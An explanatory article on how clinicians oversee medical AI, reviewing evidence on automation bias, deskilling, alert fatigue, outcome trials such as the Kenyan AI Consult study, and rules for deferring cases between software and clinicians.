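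The experiments also gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Most studies never told participants after each case whether they had been right. Joint performance was better in those that did, and the AI's explanations seemed to help only when participants also got this feedback. The studies differed in other ways, so feedback may not be the cause. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, found that the benefits of human-AI teamwork depended on training and on how well clinicians' trust matched the system's reliability.

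Clinicians change how they use their veto as they gain experience, though not necessarily for the better. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, the share of flagged clots that radiologists rejected fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year. Individual radiologists still varied widely, from rejecting half of the flags to accepting nearly all of them.

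In the formula's terms, *d* fell sharply. The drop is good if the radiologists stopped rejecting real clots, but bad if they stopped noticing false ones. The rejection rate doesn't show which happened, because it contains neither *p* nor *q*. A hospital could estimate *p* and *q* with a blind review of the disputed scans.

A hospital would need many disputes between a radiologist and the system to tell whether her veto helps. Suppose reviewers side with her in 55 of 100 disputes over whether there is a clot. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so her veto could still be doing harm. With 400 disputes and the same 55 percent rate, the margin shrinks to about 5 points, just enough to conclude that the veto helps. A single radiologist may take years to have that many disputes, so a hospital would often have to judge the veto for a whole department, even though some radiologists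 use it much better than others.

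## Can clinicians catch the system's errors and keep their skills?

A clinician's veto is useful only if she notices when the system is wrong, and she gets less practice at noticing as the system improves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which is about people who monitor automated factories and aircraft. She pointed out that engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure it is working.

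Bainbridge gave several reasons why operators do this badly. Even a motivated person can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. People who only watch also lose the skill they need to run the process by hand. Automation tends to fail when something unusual has happened, so an out-of-practice operator has to take over just when the job is hardest. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training people.

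Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024), in *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, give the crash of Air France 447 as an example. In 2009 ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft and never recovered, and all 228 people on board died.

Rare errors are also harder to see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for a target in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Harmful errors would be even rarer for a nurse checking refill drafts from software that makes one such error in 500 drafts.

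David Lyell of Macquarie University told The Medical Republic (*Do AI doctors dream of electric patients?*) that clinicians who use decision support are now "supervising a machine that's performing the task". Supervising can change what they look for. A radiologist who starts with a suggested diagnosis may look mainly for signs that it is right, instead of searching the whole image as they would have to without one.

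### Experiments with deliberate errors

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using a standard scale. The researchers made up a suggested rating for each mammogram and presented it as the output of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right and 20% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists fell from 81% to 25%, and very experienced ones from 82% to 46%.

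Experienced clinicians did better but still got most of these mammograms wrong. The problem is probably smaller in practice, because no patient was at risk in the experiment and real products don't err in 30% of cases.

A missing flag can mislead clinicians too. *Augmentation or erosion?* also describes an experiment in which ten readers from Britain's breast screening service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% when working alone but only 39% with its prompts.

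How much this harms joint performance depends on how much the AI misses. With the hypothetical tool that finds 95% of lung nodules, a radiologist who finds 71% of the rest raises the total to about 98.5%. If she finds only 39% of the rest, the total is about 97%, which is still better than the tool alone. The readers did add something as a safety net, but less than their unaided results suggested. The exact figures are uncertain because the study had only ten readers and an unusual number of AI errors.

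Language models raise the same problem, and their output is harder to check. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot in a second or two, but checking a proposed diagnosis can take as much reasoning as reaching one. In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. The physicians could consult or ignore recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half, chosen at random, got the model's real recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

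*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the physicians given faulty advice averaged 73% and the others averaged 85%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's answers critically. The course didn't prevent the loss. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison. Making the advice optional didn't prevent the loss either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model.

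Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu, who study how physicians make diagnoses, reply that any wrong information has this effect. A misleading note from a colleague might have lowered the physicians' scores just as much. To test this, researchers would need a control group that received the same errors from a person. If that group did equally badly, the problem would be bad advice in general rather than automation.

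*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether physicians respond differently to advice on chest X-rays when they are told it comes from an AI system. The study showed eight cases to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts wrote all of the advice, and two pieces of it were wrong. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it was labelled as AI, but wrong advice reduced accuracy by a similar amount under either label.

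This supports the reply, though the label may matter in other circumstances. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a later study with the same materials, used only correct advice. Physicians in that study were more accurate when they thought the advice came from AI.

Even if advice from software is no more misleading than advice from a colleague, it can mislead physicians far more often. Physicians usually ask a colleague about only a few difficult cases, after looking at the evidence themselves. Software can offer advice on every case before they have looked, and the same product may repeat a mistake in hundreds of hospitals.

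Neither trial had a group that worked without advice, so neither can show whether advice helps overall. Only half of the cases in the Pakistani trial contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the other cases, the gap on the faulty ones was about 28 points. That gap is the sum of the points that right advice adds and the points that wrong advice takes away. If right advice adds 25 points and wrong advice takes away 3, physicians benefit on average as long as less than about 89% of the advice is wrong. If those figures are reversed, the advice does net harm once more than about 11% of it is wrong.

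Individual clinicians also differ in how well they catch wrong advice. In the X-ray study, 28% of radiologists rejected all the wrong advice they received, but another 28% got the diagnosis wrong every time the advice was wrong. Some of the second group had good overall scores, so a hospital couldn't have identified them from their average accuracy.

Evidence from real care is more reassuring. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians corrected three-quarters of a computer's mistaken diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They accepted the rest, and some patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

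The randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. Notes by doctors who received the assessments were indistinguishable from notes by doctors who didn't. The researchers see this as strong evidence against copying. It could also mean that the doctors paid little attention to the assessments, in which case the chatbot can't have improved their decisions much.

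### Skills after months of assistance

The most widely discussed evidence of deskilling comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 experienced endoscopists (doctors who perform colonoscopies) at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible polyps, then used it on some days and not on others. In the three months before this, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without the software.

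The drop of 6 percentage points is an estimate, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 10 points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the endoscopists had come to depend on the software and looked less carefully without it. They cite an experiment in which people moved their eyes less while watching colonoscopy videos with the software on.

However, the study didn't randomise patients between the earlier and later periods, and the centres' work changed midway through. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme for most of the year. The centres used the free capacity to take patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the endoscopists may have been more rushed. The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but the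 study couldn't adjust for every difference between the two periods.

The study also lacked data on how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford, considers this an important gap. Zhou adds that the detection rates were low to begin with, so the result may not apply to American endoscopists, whose target is 35%. The biggest drops were at the two centres with the highest starting rates, which may have had an unusually good three months before they started using the software.

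On days with the software, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also less than the original 28.4%. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the software may have only partly made up for the skill the endoscopists had lost.

If the loss was real, it would cast doubt on the colonoscopy trials that favour assistance. Endoscopists in those trials often worked both with and without the software, so the software might have seemed to help partly because using it had made them worse at working without it. A much larger study of American veterans' hospitals avoids this problem by comparing 42 facilities that received the software with 97 that didn't. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where the software was available and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% elsewhere,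 so the gain in that network was probably real. Jason Dominitz, the study's first author, still considers deskilling an open question.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of skill among 13 endoscopists in Norway. They performed about 5,000 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. They found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of patients in the first phase and 30.0% in the last.

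Mori worked on both studies. The Norwegian team suggests that the results may differ because the Polish endoscopists were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up. Perhaps any loss of attention fades once people know they won't be using the software again. But the experienced Norwegians had found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything. The software did help the seven less experienced endoscopists, but three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

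A Japanese hospital had adenoma-detection software in half of its examination rooms for three years. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 of the hospital's colonoscopies and found that detection didn't decline in the rooms without the software. But endoscopists normally improve over three years, which could hide some deskilling.

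A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that endoscopists working without the software found more large adenomas than those using it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the software distracts endoscopists with trivial growths. That is possible, but invasive cancers are usually hard to overlook, and the study wasn't randomised, so the rooms with and without the software may have received different patients.

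Together, these studies suggest that colonoscopy software is unlikely to cause a large, lasting loss of skill, but they don't rule out a smaller one. A better trial would randomise endoscopists, rather than days, to work with or without the software for a year or more, and test both groups without it every few months. Colonoscopy may also be a poor guide to the effects of software that acts autonomously. An endoscopist using the software still steers the camera and examines the bowel in every procedure, while a nurse whose software renews prescriptions on its own may stop checking potassium levels.

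### Alert fatigue

Clinicians can also miss errors because of alert fatigue, which means they receive so many warnings that they stop taking them in. Van Cauwenberge and colleagues cite a finding that clinicians ignore between 49% and 96% of the medication alerts that interrupt their work. Physicians in the Ghent interviews dreaded getting more alerts, and one said, "I do not want 199 notifications".

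Ignoring an alert is sometimes correct. In the earlier refill example, 95 of the system's 140 flags were needless, so a nurse who ignored 68% of all the flags could have made no errors, or she could have ignored most of the warnings about real dangers. We can't tell which from the rate alone, and the same is true of the radiologists who rejected fewer flagged clots over time.

*Augmentation or erosion?* gives an example of how clinicians may learn to ignore warnings when most of them are false. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, 88% of its alerts were false and it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

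The same nurse can have both alert fatigue and automation bias, though they look like opposites. She may dismiss a warning from a system that is usually wrong and sign a draft from one that is usually right, without looking closely at either.

### Countermeasures and their costs

Clinicians who have to record their own judgement before seeing the system's answer stay in practice and can't simply copy it. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this approach in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer over the task.

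So this method protects clinicians from bad advice partly by making them resist good advice too. Answering first made no clear difference in *From Tool to Teammate*, but the knee radiologists described earlier also answered first, and they usually kept their answer even when it was wrong. Where the system is much more accurate than its clinicians, a clinic that uses this method should expect to lose some of the accuracy the system could add.

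How much time unaided decisions add depends on the task. A radiologist has to look at the scan anyway. But if an unaided refill decision takes three minutes, making one for each of 200 requests would take ten hours and defeat the purpose of the software. Doing it for a random tenth of the requests would take one hour and give the clinic a regular measure of how accurate its nurses are without help.

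**Seeded test cases.** Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, then tells the screeners whether they spotted them. A clinic could do the same with faulty prescription drafts, as long as the software withdrew each one before it reached a pharmacy. A nurse who reviews 200 drafts a day would normally see a harmful error every two or three days. Adding two seeded errors a day would make errors about six times as common and add only a few minutes of work.

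After 20 working days, the clinic would have 40 results. If she had caught 30 of the inserted errors, her catch rate would be 75%, plus or minus about 13 percentage points. The clinic would learn far more this way than by waiting for real harm. But people who expect more errors also tend to raise more false alarms, so the clinic should check whether she has started rejecting good drafts. The test also covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to insert.

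Gaube and colleagues suggest a related training method in which clinicians work through a library of cases chosen to show where the system is strong and weak. The training takes time only before the system goes live, but clinicians may forget what they learned.

**Scheduled unassisted practice.** Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control for a short period in every shift. The colonoscopy studies give little idea of how much practice is enough. The Polish endoscopists worked without the software in nearly half of their later procedures, and their unaided detection still fell. The Japanese hospital did a similar share of procedures without the software and saw no decline.

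This practice can harm patients if the software really helps. In the veterans' study, the software's advantage was about 5 percentage points, so a clinic that switched it off for one colonoscopy in ten would miss all of the adenomas in about 5 more patients out of every 1,000. Endoscopists could avoid this by practising on recorded examinations, though that would take up their time. For scans, a radiologist can read the image without the software first, then check its answer before sending the report, which keeps most of the benefit for the patient.

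**Showing fewer, better-chosen alerts** is the only countermeasure here that should save time. In 2009 Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same list of drug interactions. One ranked its alerts by severity and interrupted prescribers only for the more serious ones, while the other interrupted them for all of them. Prescribers accepted 29% of the alerts that interrupted them at the first hospital and 10% at the second. For the most dangerous interactions, the figures were 100% and 34%, partly because the first hospital blocked those orders.

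Software that blocks prescriptions can delay treatment patients need. In a trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues made it almost impossible to prescribe a particular antibiotic with the blood thinner warfarin. Prescribers gave up the combination in 57% of cases, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had waited too long for drugs they needed. When the software may lack information about why a patient needs a drug, letting prescribers override it by giving a reason is safer than blocking the order completely.

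A warning can also indicate how far to trust a particular recommendation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. Some also saw the model's general accuracy on tests and a rating for each recommendation, with a traffic light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. This result is promising because a traffic light takes only seconds to read.

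However, the ratings came from three other language models, and the researchers had inserted the errors. Other models may easily detect an inserted error but miss the mistakes ChatGPT makes naturally, because they may make the same ones. The trial also tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped.

Clinicians often want advice only when they ask for it. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, showed mock alerts to 11 clinicians in Atlanta, and ten preferred an opt-in design. Gaube and colleagues also propose giving advice only on request, to reduce over-reliance. This saves time and lets clinicians think first, but they will miss good advice whenever they don't realise they need it. In the Pakistani trial, physicians could choose whether to consult GPT-4o, and its errors still misled them.

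Even with these measures, a nurse's review may not be worth the time. Bienefeld and colleagues, who surveyed 19 data scientists and interviewed 61 intensive care clinicians, conclude that full automation may be safer in that case, provided that the system is at least as reliable as people. If it is less reliable, they would either stop relying on it or stop holding clinicians accountable for its results. A hospital could prepare for computer failures by having a small group of clinicians keep practicing the work themselves, instead of asking every clinician to supervise software that almost never makes mistakes.

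## Do more accurate decisions lead to healthier patients?

A correct decision helps a patient only if it changes what happens to her. Suppose a nurse notices that a patient taking lisinopril is overdue for a potassium test, orders one, and finds a normal level. The decision was right, but it didn't make the patient healthier. Most studies that compare clinicians with software score only the decisions.

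Researchers distinguish process from outcome, following a scheme that the physician Avedis Donabedian proposed in 1966. Process is what clinicians do, such as reaching the right diagnosis or following a guideline, and outcome is what happens to the patient, such as recovering from an infection or avoiding a stroke. Donabedian's third category, structure, includes staff and equipment.

Hospital physician Sumant Ranji objects in his reply to the JAMA essay (*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*) that much of the essay's evidence concerns process. For decades, hospitals have picked processes that seemed linked to good outcomes, measured them, and got staff to perform them more often. Some of these processes helped patients, but hospitals adopted others widely on weak evidence. The measures also tended to miss trust, communication and unintended harm. Ranji thinks people who evaluate AI could repeat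 these mistakes.

In the early 2000s, American hospitals began reporting how many pneumonia patients received antibiotics within four hours of arriving. Manreet Kanwar and colleagues studied one hospital in 2007 and found that more patients were getting antibiotics in time, but a smaller share of those admitted with a pneumonia diagnosis turned out to have it. Physicians had apparently started treating people before they were sure of the diagnosis.

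Error counts have the same limitation, since preventing a few dangerous errors can help patients more than preventing many harmless ones.

### A language model in Kenyan primary care

Ranji's main example is a trial in Kenya. It was one of the first randomised trials to test whether generative AI improves patients' health, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from 16 clinics that the company Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, provide much of Kenya's primary care because physicians are scarce. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with a tool called AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled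 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

AI Consult works inside the clinics' electronic record:

1. When the officer finishes typing in a field, such as the diagnosis, the record sends her notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, without the patient's name or other identifiers.
2. The model checks the notes against its instructions, which summarise Kenyan treatment guidelines, and returns green for no concerns, yellow for moderate ones or red for critical ones.
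3. A yellow result appears as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. A red one appears as a pop-up that she has to acknowledge.
4. She decides whether to change anything.

AI Consult was used as an adjunct, with a check on every case, and it improved the process measures. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, and officers with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for diagnosis. The improvement was about the same for treatment plans and the completeness of notes.

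Research assistants who didn't know which officers had used the tool called patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The physicians counted a treatment as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or was harmed, for instance by a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

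In these raw figures, the officers without the tool did slightly better, but the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. The busiest clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI Consult group and 401 in the other. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 45% lower to 8% higher. That is about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. So Ranji slightly overstates the result when he writes that AI "did not affect" treatment failure. The trial makes a large increase in failures unlikely, but it is too imprecise to show whether AI Consult usefully reduces failures or makes no difference.

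### Why the patients did not clearly benefit

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, had already studied AI Consult in 15 of the same clinics. Penda chose at random which officers got the tool, though the study is sometimes treated as observational when it is contrasted with the trial.

| | Earlier study, January to April 2025 | Trial, April to July 2025 |
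|---|---|---|
| Officers with and without the tool | 57 and 49 | 52 and 51 |
| Visits | Nearly 40,000 | 9,347 in the main analysis |
| Encouragement to use the tool | Coaching and individual feedback from March | No added incentives |
| Decisions | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | Better-rated diagnoses and treatment plans |
| Patients | 3.8% not feeling better after eight days, against 4.3% | Treatment failed for 2.2%, against 2.0%, before adjustment |
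| Funder | OpenAI, which also took part in the analysis | Gates Foundation |

In both studies, officers with the tool made better decisions by the measures used, but any difference in their patients' health could have been due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients in the earlier study answered the follow-up call.

The earlier results also help explain why the trial was unlikely to show a benefit. If every treatment failure resulted from the kinds of error that AI Consult reduces by 13% to 16%, and the tool prevented the same share of failures, the rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.7%. But Agweyu and colleagues had planned a trial large enough to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall to 1.7% would take more than 60,000 patients, or about 95,000 after accounting for each officer treating many of them. They write that failures were rarer than they expected, although they had planned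 for 2% and observed 2%. The bigger problem was probably their assumption that the tool would halve failures.

The benefit could be larger if AI Consult mainly prevents dangerous errors. In the earlier study, diagnostic errors fell by 31% in visits with a red alert about the diagnosis, which is some evidence of this. But some treatments fail even when the officer does everything right.

Mild illness is another likely explanation. In the earlier study, Korom and colleagues had independent physicians rate a sample of visits. The study's figures imply that officers without AI Consult made a treatment error in about 57% of visits, yet about 96% of the patients who answered the call said they felt better. Most patients in the trial had a fever or an infection, only 1.5% were over 55, and the researchers excluded anyone who needed emergency treatment. Many would have recovered whatever the officer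 prescribed. Poorly treated high blood pressure can do serious harm, but usually over years rather than within 14 days.

The most important errors may be too rare for a trial of this size to detect their effects. Two patients in the earlier study died after visits in which, according to Penda's reviewers, proper use of AI Consult might have saved them. One was a young adult with chest pain. The officer didn't have access to the tool, but it was running in the background and had raised several red alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen levels, whose officer had access but may never have seen the alerts. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths.

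Officers also left much of the advice unused. The trial's reviewers considered 92% of 1,000 red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the reviewers thought the officers' response was unjustified 72% of the time. Coaching may explain the better results in the earlier study, because before the coaching began, treatment errors were only 4% lower with AI Consult, a difference that could have been chance. The officers' failure to use good advice gives some support to autonomous use, since a system acting alone would have carried it out. But the system would also have carried out the advice in the roughly 4% of red alerts that were unsafe or inappropriate.

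Another possible explanation is that AI Consult improved officers' notes more than their care. Reviewers could judge only what officers had written, and officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record. When the trial team checked particular decisions, officers with the tool were no better at prescribing antibiotics correctly, diagnosing high blood pressure or referring malnourished children. Some of these groups were small, so the trial could have missed an improvement. Patients of officers with AI Consult did spend about 15 cents less on antibiotics on average, and running the model cost 4 cents per patient.

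Outcome measures can mislead too. In the earlier study, 7.9% of patients who received an inappropriate drug went elsewhere for more care, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate drugs. Patients may have felt taken seriously when a clinic gave them a pill. A clinic that judged its officers by how many patients went elsewhere could reward unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions.

### A smart speaker that adjusts insulin

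Medical Economics reports that the JAMA essay's evidence includes a trial in which a system changed treatment itself. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) recruited 32 people with type 2 diabetes at four Stanford clinics. Half received an Amazon smart speaker with software that adjusted their once-daily insulin. They spent about two minutes a day telling it their pre-breakfast blood sugar and how much insulin they had taken, and it told them what dose to take next. For the other half, clinicians adjusted the dose as usual.

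Patients with the speaker reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, while fewer than half of the usual-care group reached theirs during the 56-day trial. At the end, 81% of the speaker group and 25% of the usual-care group had their blood sugar under control. No patient in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

But each patient's own clinician had chosen the starting dose, the target range for blood sugar, and the instructions for changing the dose. The software applied these fixed instructions, which followed guidance from two American societies of hormone specialists. Clinicians could watch the readings as they came in and change the instructions, and they made changes for 4 of the 16 patients. They were therefore on the loop, supervising software that carried out a plan they had approved.

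So the trial provides little evidence that AI has better judgement than physicians. The speaker's advantage was that it was available every day. It changed each patient's dose about seven times on average, while patients in usual care had fewer than two changes and saw a diabetes clinician only 1.3 times in eight weeks. A nurse who phoned every morning with the same instructions might have done as well, but few clinics could afford one.

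*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Ying and colleagues in which Chinese hospitals randomly assigned patients to insulin doses from a machine-learning system or from senior endocrinologists who could give patients more attention. Over five days, patients' blood sugar was in the target range 76% of the time with the system and 74% with the endocrinologists, which was not a clear difference. Physicians reviewed the system's recommendations and accepted 98.9% of them.

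The Stanford trial probably overestimates the speaker's benefit. Blood sugar got worse in the usual-care group, some of those patients kept incomplete records, and patients reported most of the data themselves. The trial had only 32 people, so the difference between the groups in the share with controlled blood sugar could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 91 percentage points.

Blood sugar is also only a stand-in for the outcomes that matter most, such as blindness, kidney failure and death. Long trials have shown that controlling it reduces damage to the eyes and kidneys, so it is a better guide to health than a score for diagnosis. But lower blood sugar isn't always better. In ACCORD, a trial of about 10,000 people with type 2 diabetes, intensive treatment lowered blood sugar as intended, but researchers halted it in 2008 because 257 patients receiving it had died, compared with 203 receiving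 standard treatment. ACCORD's target was much stricter than the speaker's, so this isn't a reason to expect the speaker to be dangerous. However, eight weeks is too short to show whether the speaker prevents complications.

### Real patients, but no outcomes

Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, studied 461 visits by real patients to a virtual urgent care clinic run by the Los Angeles hospital Cedars-Sinai. This is the study Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite. It compared the quality of decisions but didn't measure whether patients got better.

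The clinic had 1,023 visits during the study. According to Sensible Medicine, the researchers kept the 733 that involved common complaints, mainly respiratory and urinary. They then dropped 94 with incomplete records, 133 in which the software's confidence was too low for it to make a recommendation, and 45 in which the clinician wasn't a physician. The results cover fewer than half of the visits, and probably the easier ones.

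The software and the physician agreed completely in 57% of the remaining cases. epocrates reports that expert physicians rated the software's recommendations optimal in 77% of cases and the physicians' in 67%. The experts gave both the same score in 68% of cases, preferred the software in 21% and preferred the physician in 11%.

However, the experts knew which recommendations came from the software, and employees of K Health, the software's maker, helped judge them. If this led the experts to reverse their preference in one case in 20, it would account for the software's whole lead. The experts also disagreed sharply with each other in more than half of the cases where the software and physician differed, so the right answer was often unclear.

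Caroline Goldzweig, one of the senior researchers, says in ConsultantLive's *Cedars Sinai study finds AI tool could improve care* that the main uncertainty is whether the physicians read the software's recommendations. If they did, their changes made the advice worse. If they didn't, the study compared the software with unaided physicians and can't show the effect of letting physicians overrule it.

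### A trial with three arms

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need to compare patients treated by a clinician alone, by a clinician with the system's advice, and by the system alone. The Kenyan trial had no group treated by the system alone, and the insulin trial had no group treated by clinicians with the system's advice. Several of the language-model trials described earlier compared all three approaches, but the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* cautions that such results don't establish safety or effectiveness in real care.

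High blood pressure would suit a trial with patients because it is common, usually develops slowly, and has well-understood treatments. The arms could work like this:

- **Clinician alone.** A clinician chooses and adjusts the drugs, using ordinary references.
- **Assisted clinician.** She sees the system's recommendation for each patient and can override it.
- **System alone.** The system chooses and adjusts the drugs, and a clinician takes over only if the system defers or the patient has an emergency.

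Comparing the first two arms would show whether the advice helps. Comparing the last two would show whether patients benefit from a clinician's veto, the main point of dispute between the JAMA essay and the medical associations. Comparing the first and last would matter most to a clinic deciding between a long wait for a clinician and software that is available now.

Strokes would be the most convincing outcome, but they are too rare for most trials. If 1% of patients have a stroke each year, a one-year trial would need about 35,000 patients per arm to detect a drop to 0.8%. A trial would need only about 400 per arm to detect a 3-point difference in blood pressure, assuming that readings typically vary between patients by about 15 points. Large drug trials have shown that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes, so much of Ranji's objection to process measures does not apply to blood pressure.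 Researchers should also record hospital admissions, dangerous potassium levels, falls caused by low blood pressure, waiting times, costs, and whether patients understood and trusted their care.

They should report serious harm separately, because a good average can hide it. The same supplement describes a test called NOHARM, in which researchers gave 31 language models 100 real cases that primary care physicians had referred to specialists. The models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22% of cases, and a model's scores on other medical tests only moderately predicted its safety.

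The system alone wouldn't have to do better than the assisted clinician to be worth using, since it would probably be cheaper and easier to reach. But finding no clear difference between them isn't enough to show that the system is as good, because a very small trial would rarely detect a difference even if there were one. Researchers should decide beforehand how much worse the system's results could acceptably be, perhaps 2 points of blood pressure, and recruit enough patients to rule out a larger gap. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that their trial had no such limit for safety.

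The arms also have to stay distinct. The Kenyan trial began four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in its control group may already have learned from AI Consult. Colleagues in the same clinic can also pass on what they learn. Assigning whole clinics to each arm would reduce this problem but take more patients. Patients treated by the system alone would need to give consent, and an independent board should be able to stop the trial. If a physician watches every case, the researchers should report each time she steps in, because otherwise they might credit the system with a result that depended on her.

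Software can change faster than even a well-designed trial can evaluate it. Developers had already released stronger models by the time Agweyu and colleagues published their results for GPT-4o. Repeating a year-long trial for every new model would be impractical, but a clinic could test an update on stored cases and then monitor blood pressure and serious harm after introducing it. The clinic would need a new trial if the update changed which decisions the system made alone, or if patients' outcomes began to worsen.

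## Sorting cases by who decides them better: screening and deferral

A three-arm trial compares averages, so even if the system and the clinicians did equally well overall, the system might be better with some patients and the clinicians with others. A clinic that sent each patient to whichever was better for that patient would do better than either alone. Deferral is meant to exploit this, as are the separate roles that Rajpurkar and Topol propose in radiology. Sorting the patients is difficult because it has to be done before anyone knows the right answers.

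### The rule and an example

Let *s* be the chance that the system gets a particular case wrong, and *k* the chance that the clinician does. Let *H* be the harm an error would do and *T* the cost of the clinician's time, measured on the same scale. The system should pass the case on when

*sH* > *kH* + *T*,

which is the same as saying that *s* − *k* is greater than *T*/*H*. If an error does $1,000 of harm and the clinician's time costs $50, the system should defer only if it is more than 5 percentage points likelier to err than she is. Being unsure isn't enough. A system with a 40% chance of error should keep the case if the clinician would do no better.

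Suppose that a clinic has 10,000 cases, of which 8,000 are clear and 2,000 are not.

| Cases | Number | System's errors | Clinician's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 8,000 | 80 (1%) | 400 (5%) |
| Unclear | 2,000 | 600 (30%) | 300 (15%) |
| All | 10,000 | 680 | 700 |

A trial would find little difference between the clinician and the system. But if the system decides the clear cases and the clinician decides the unclear ones, they make only 380 errors, and she sees a fifth of the patients. At $50 a case, her time is worth paying for, because the system's error rate on the unclear cases is 15 percentage points higher than hers. If her time cost $200 a case, the threshold for deferring to her would rise to 20 points, and the system should decide every case, even though this would lead to 300 more errors. A hospital that finds those extra errors unacceptable has probably set *H* too low.

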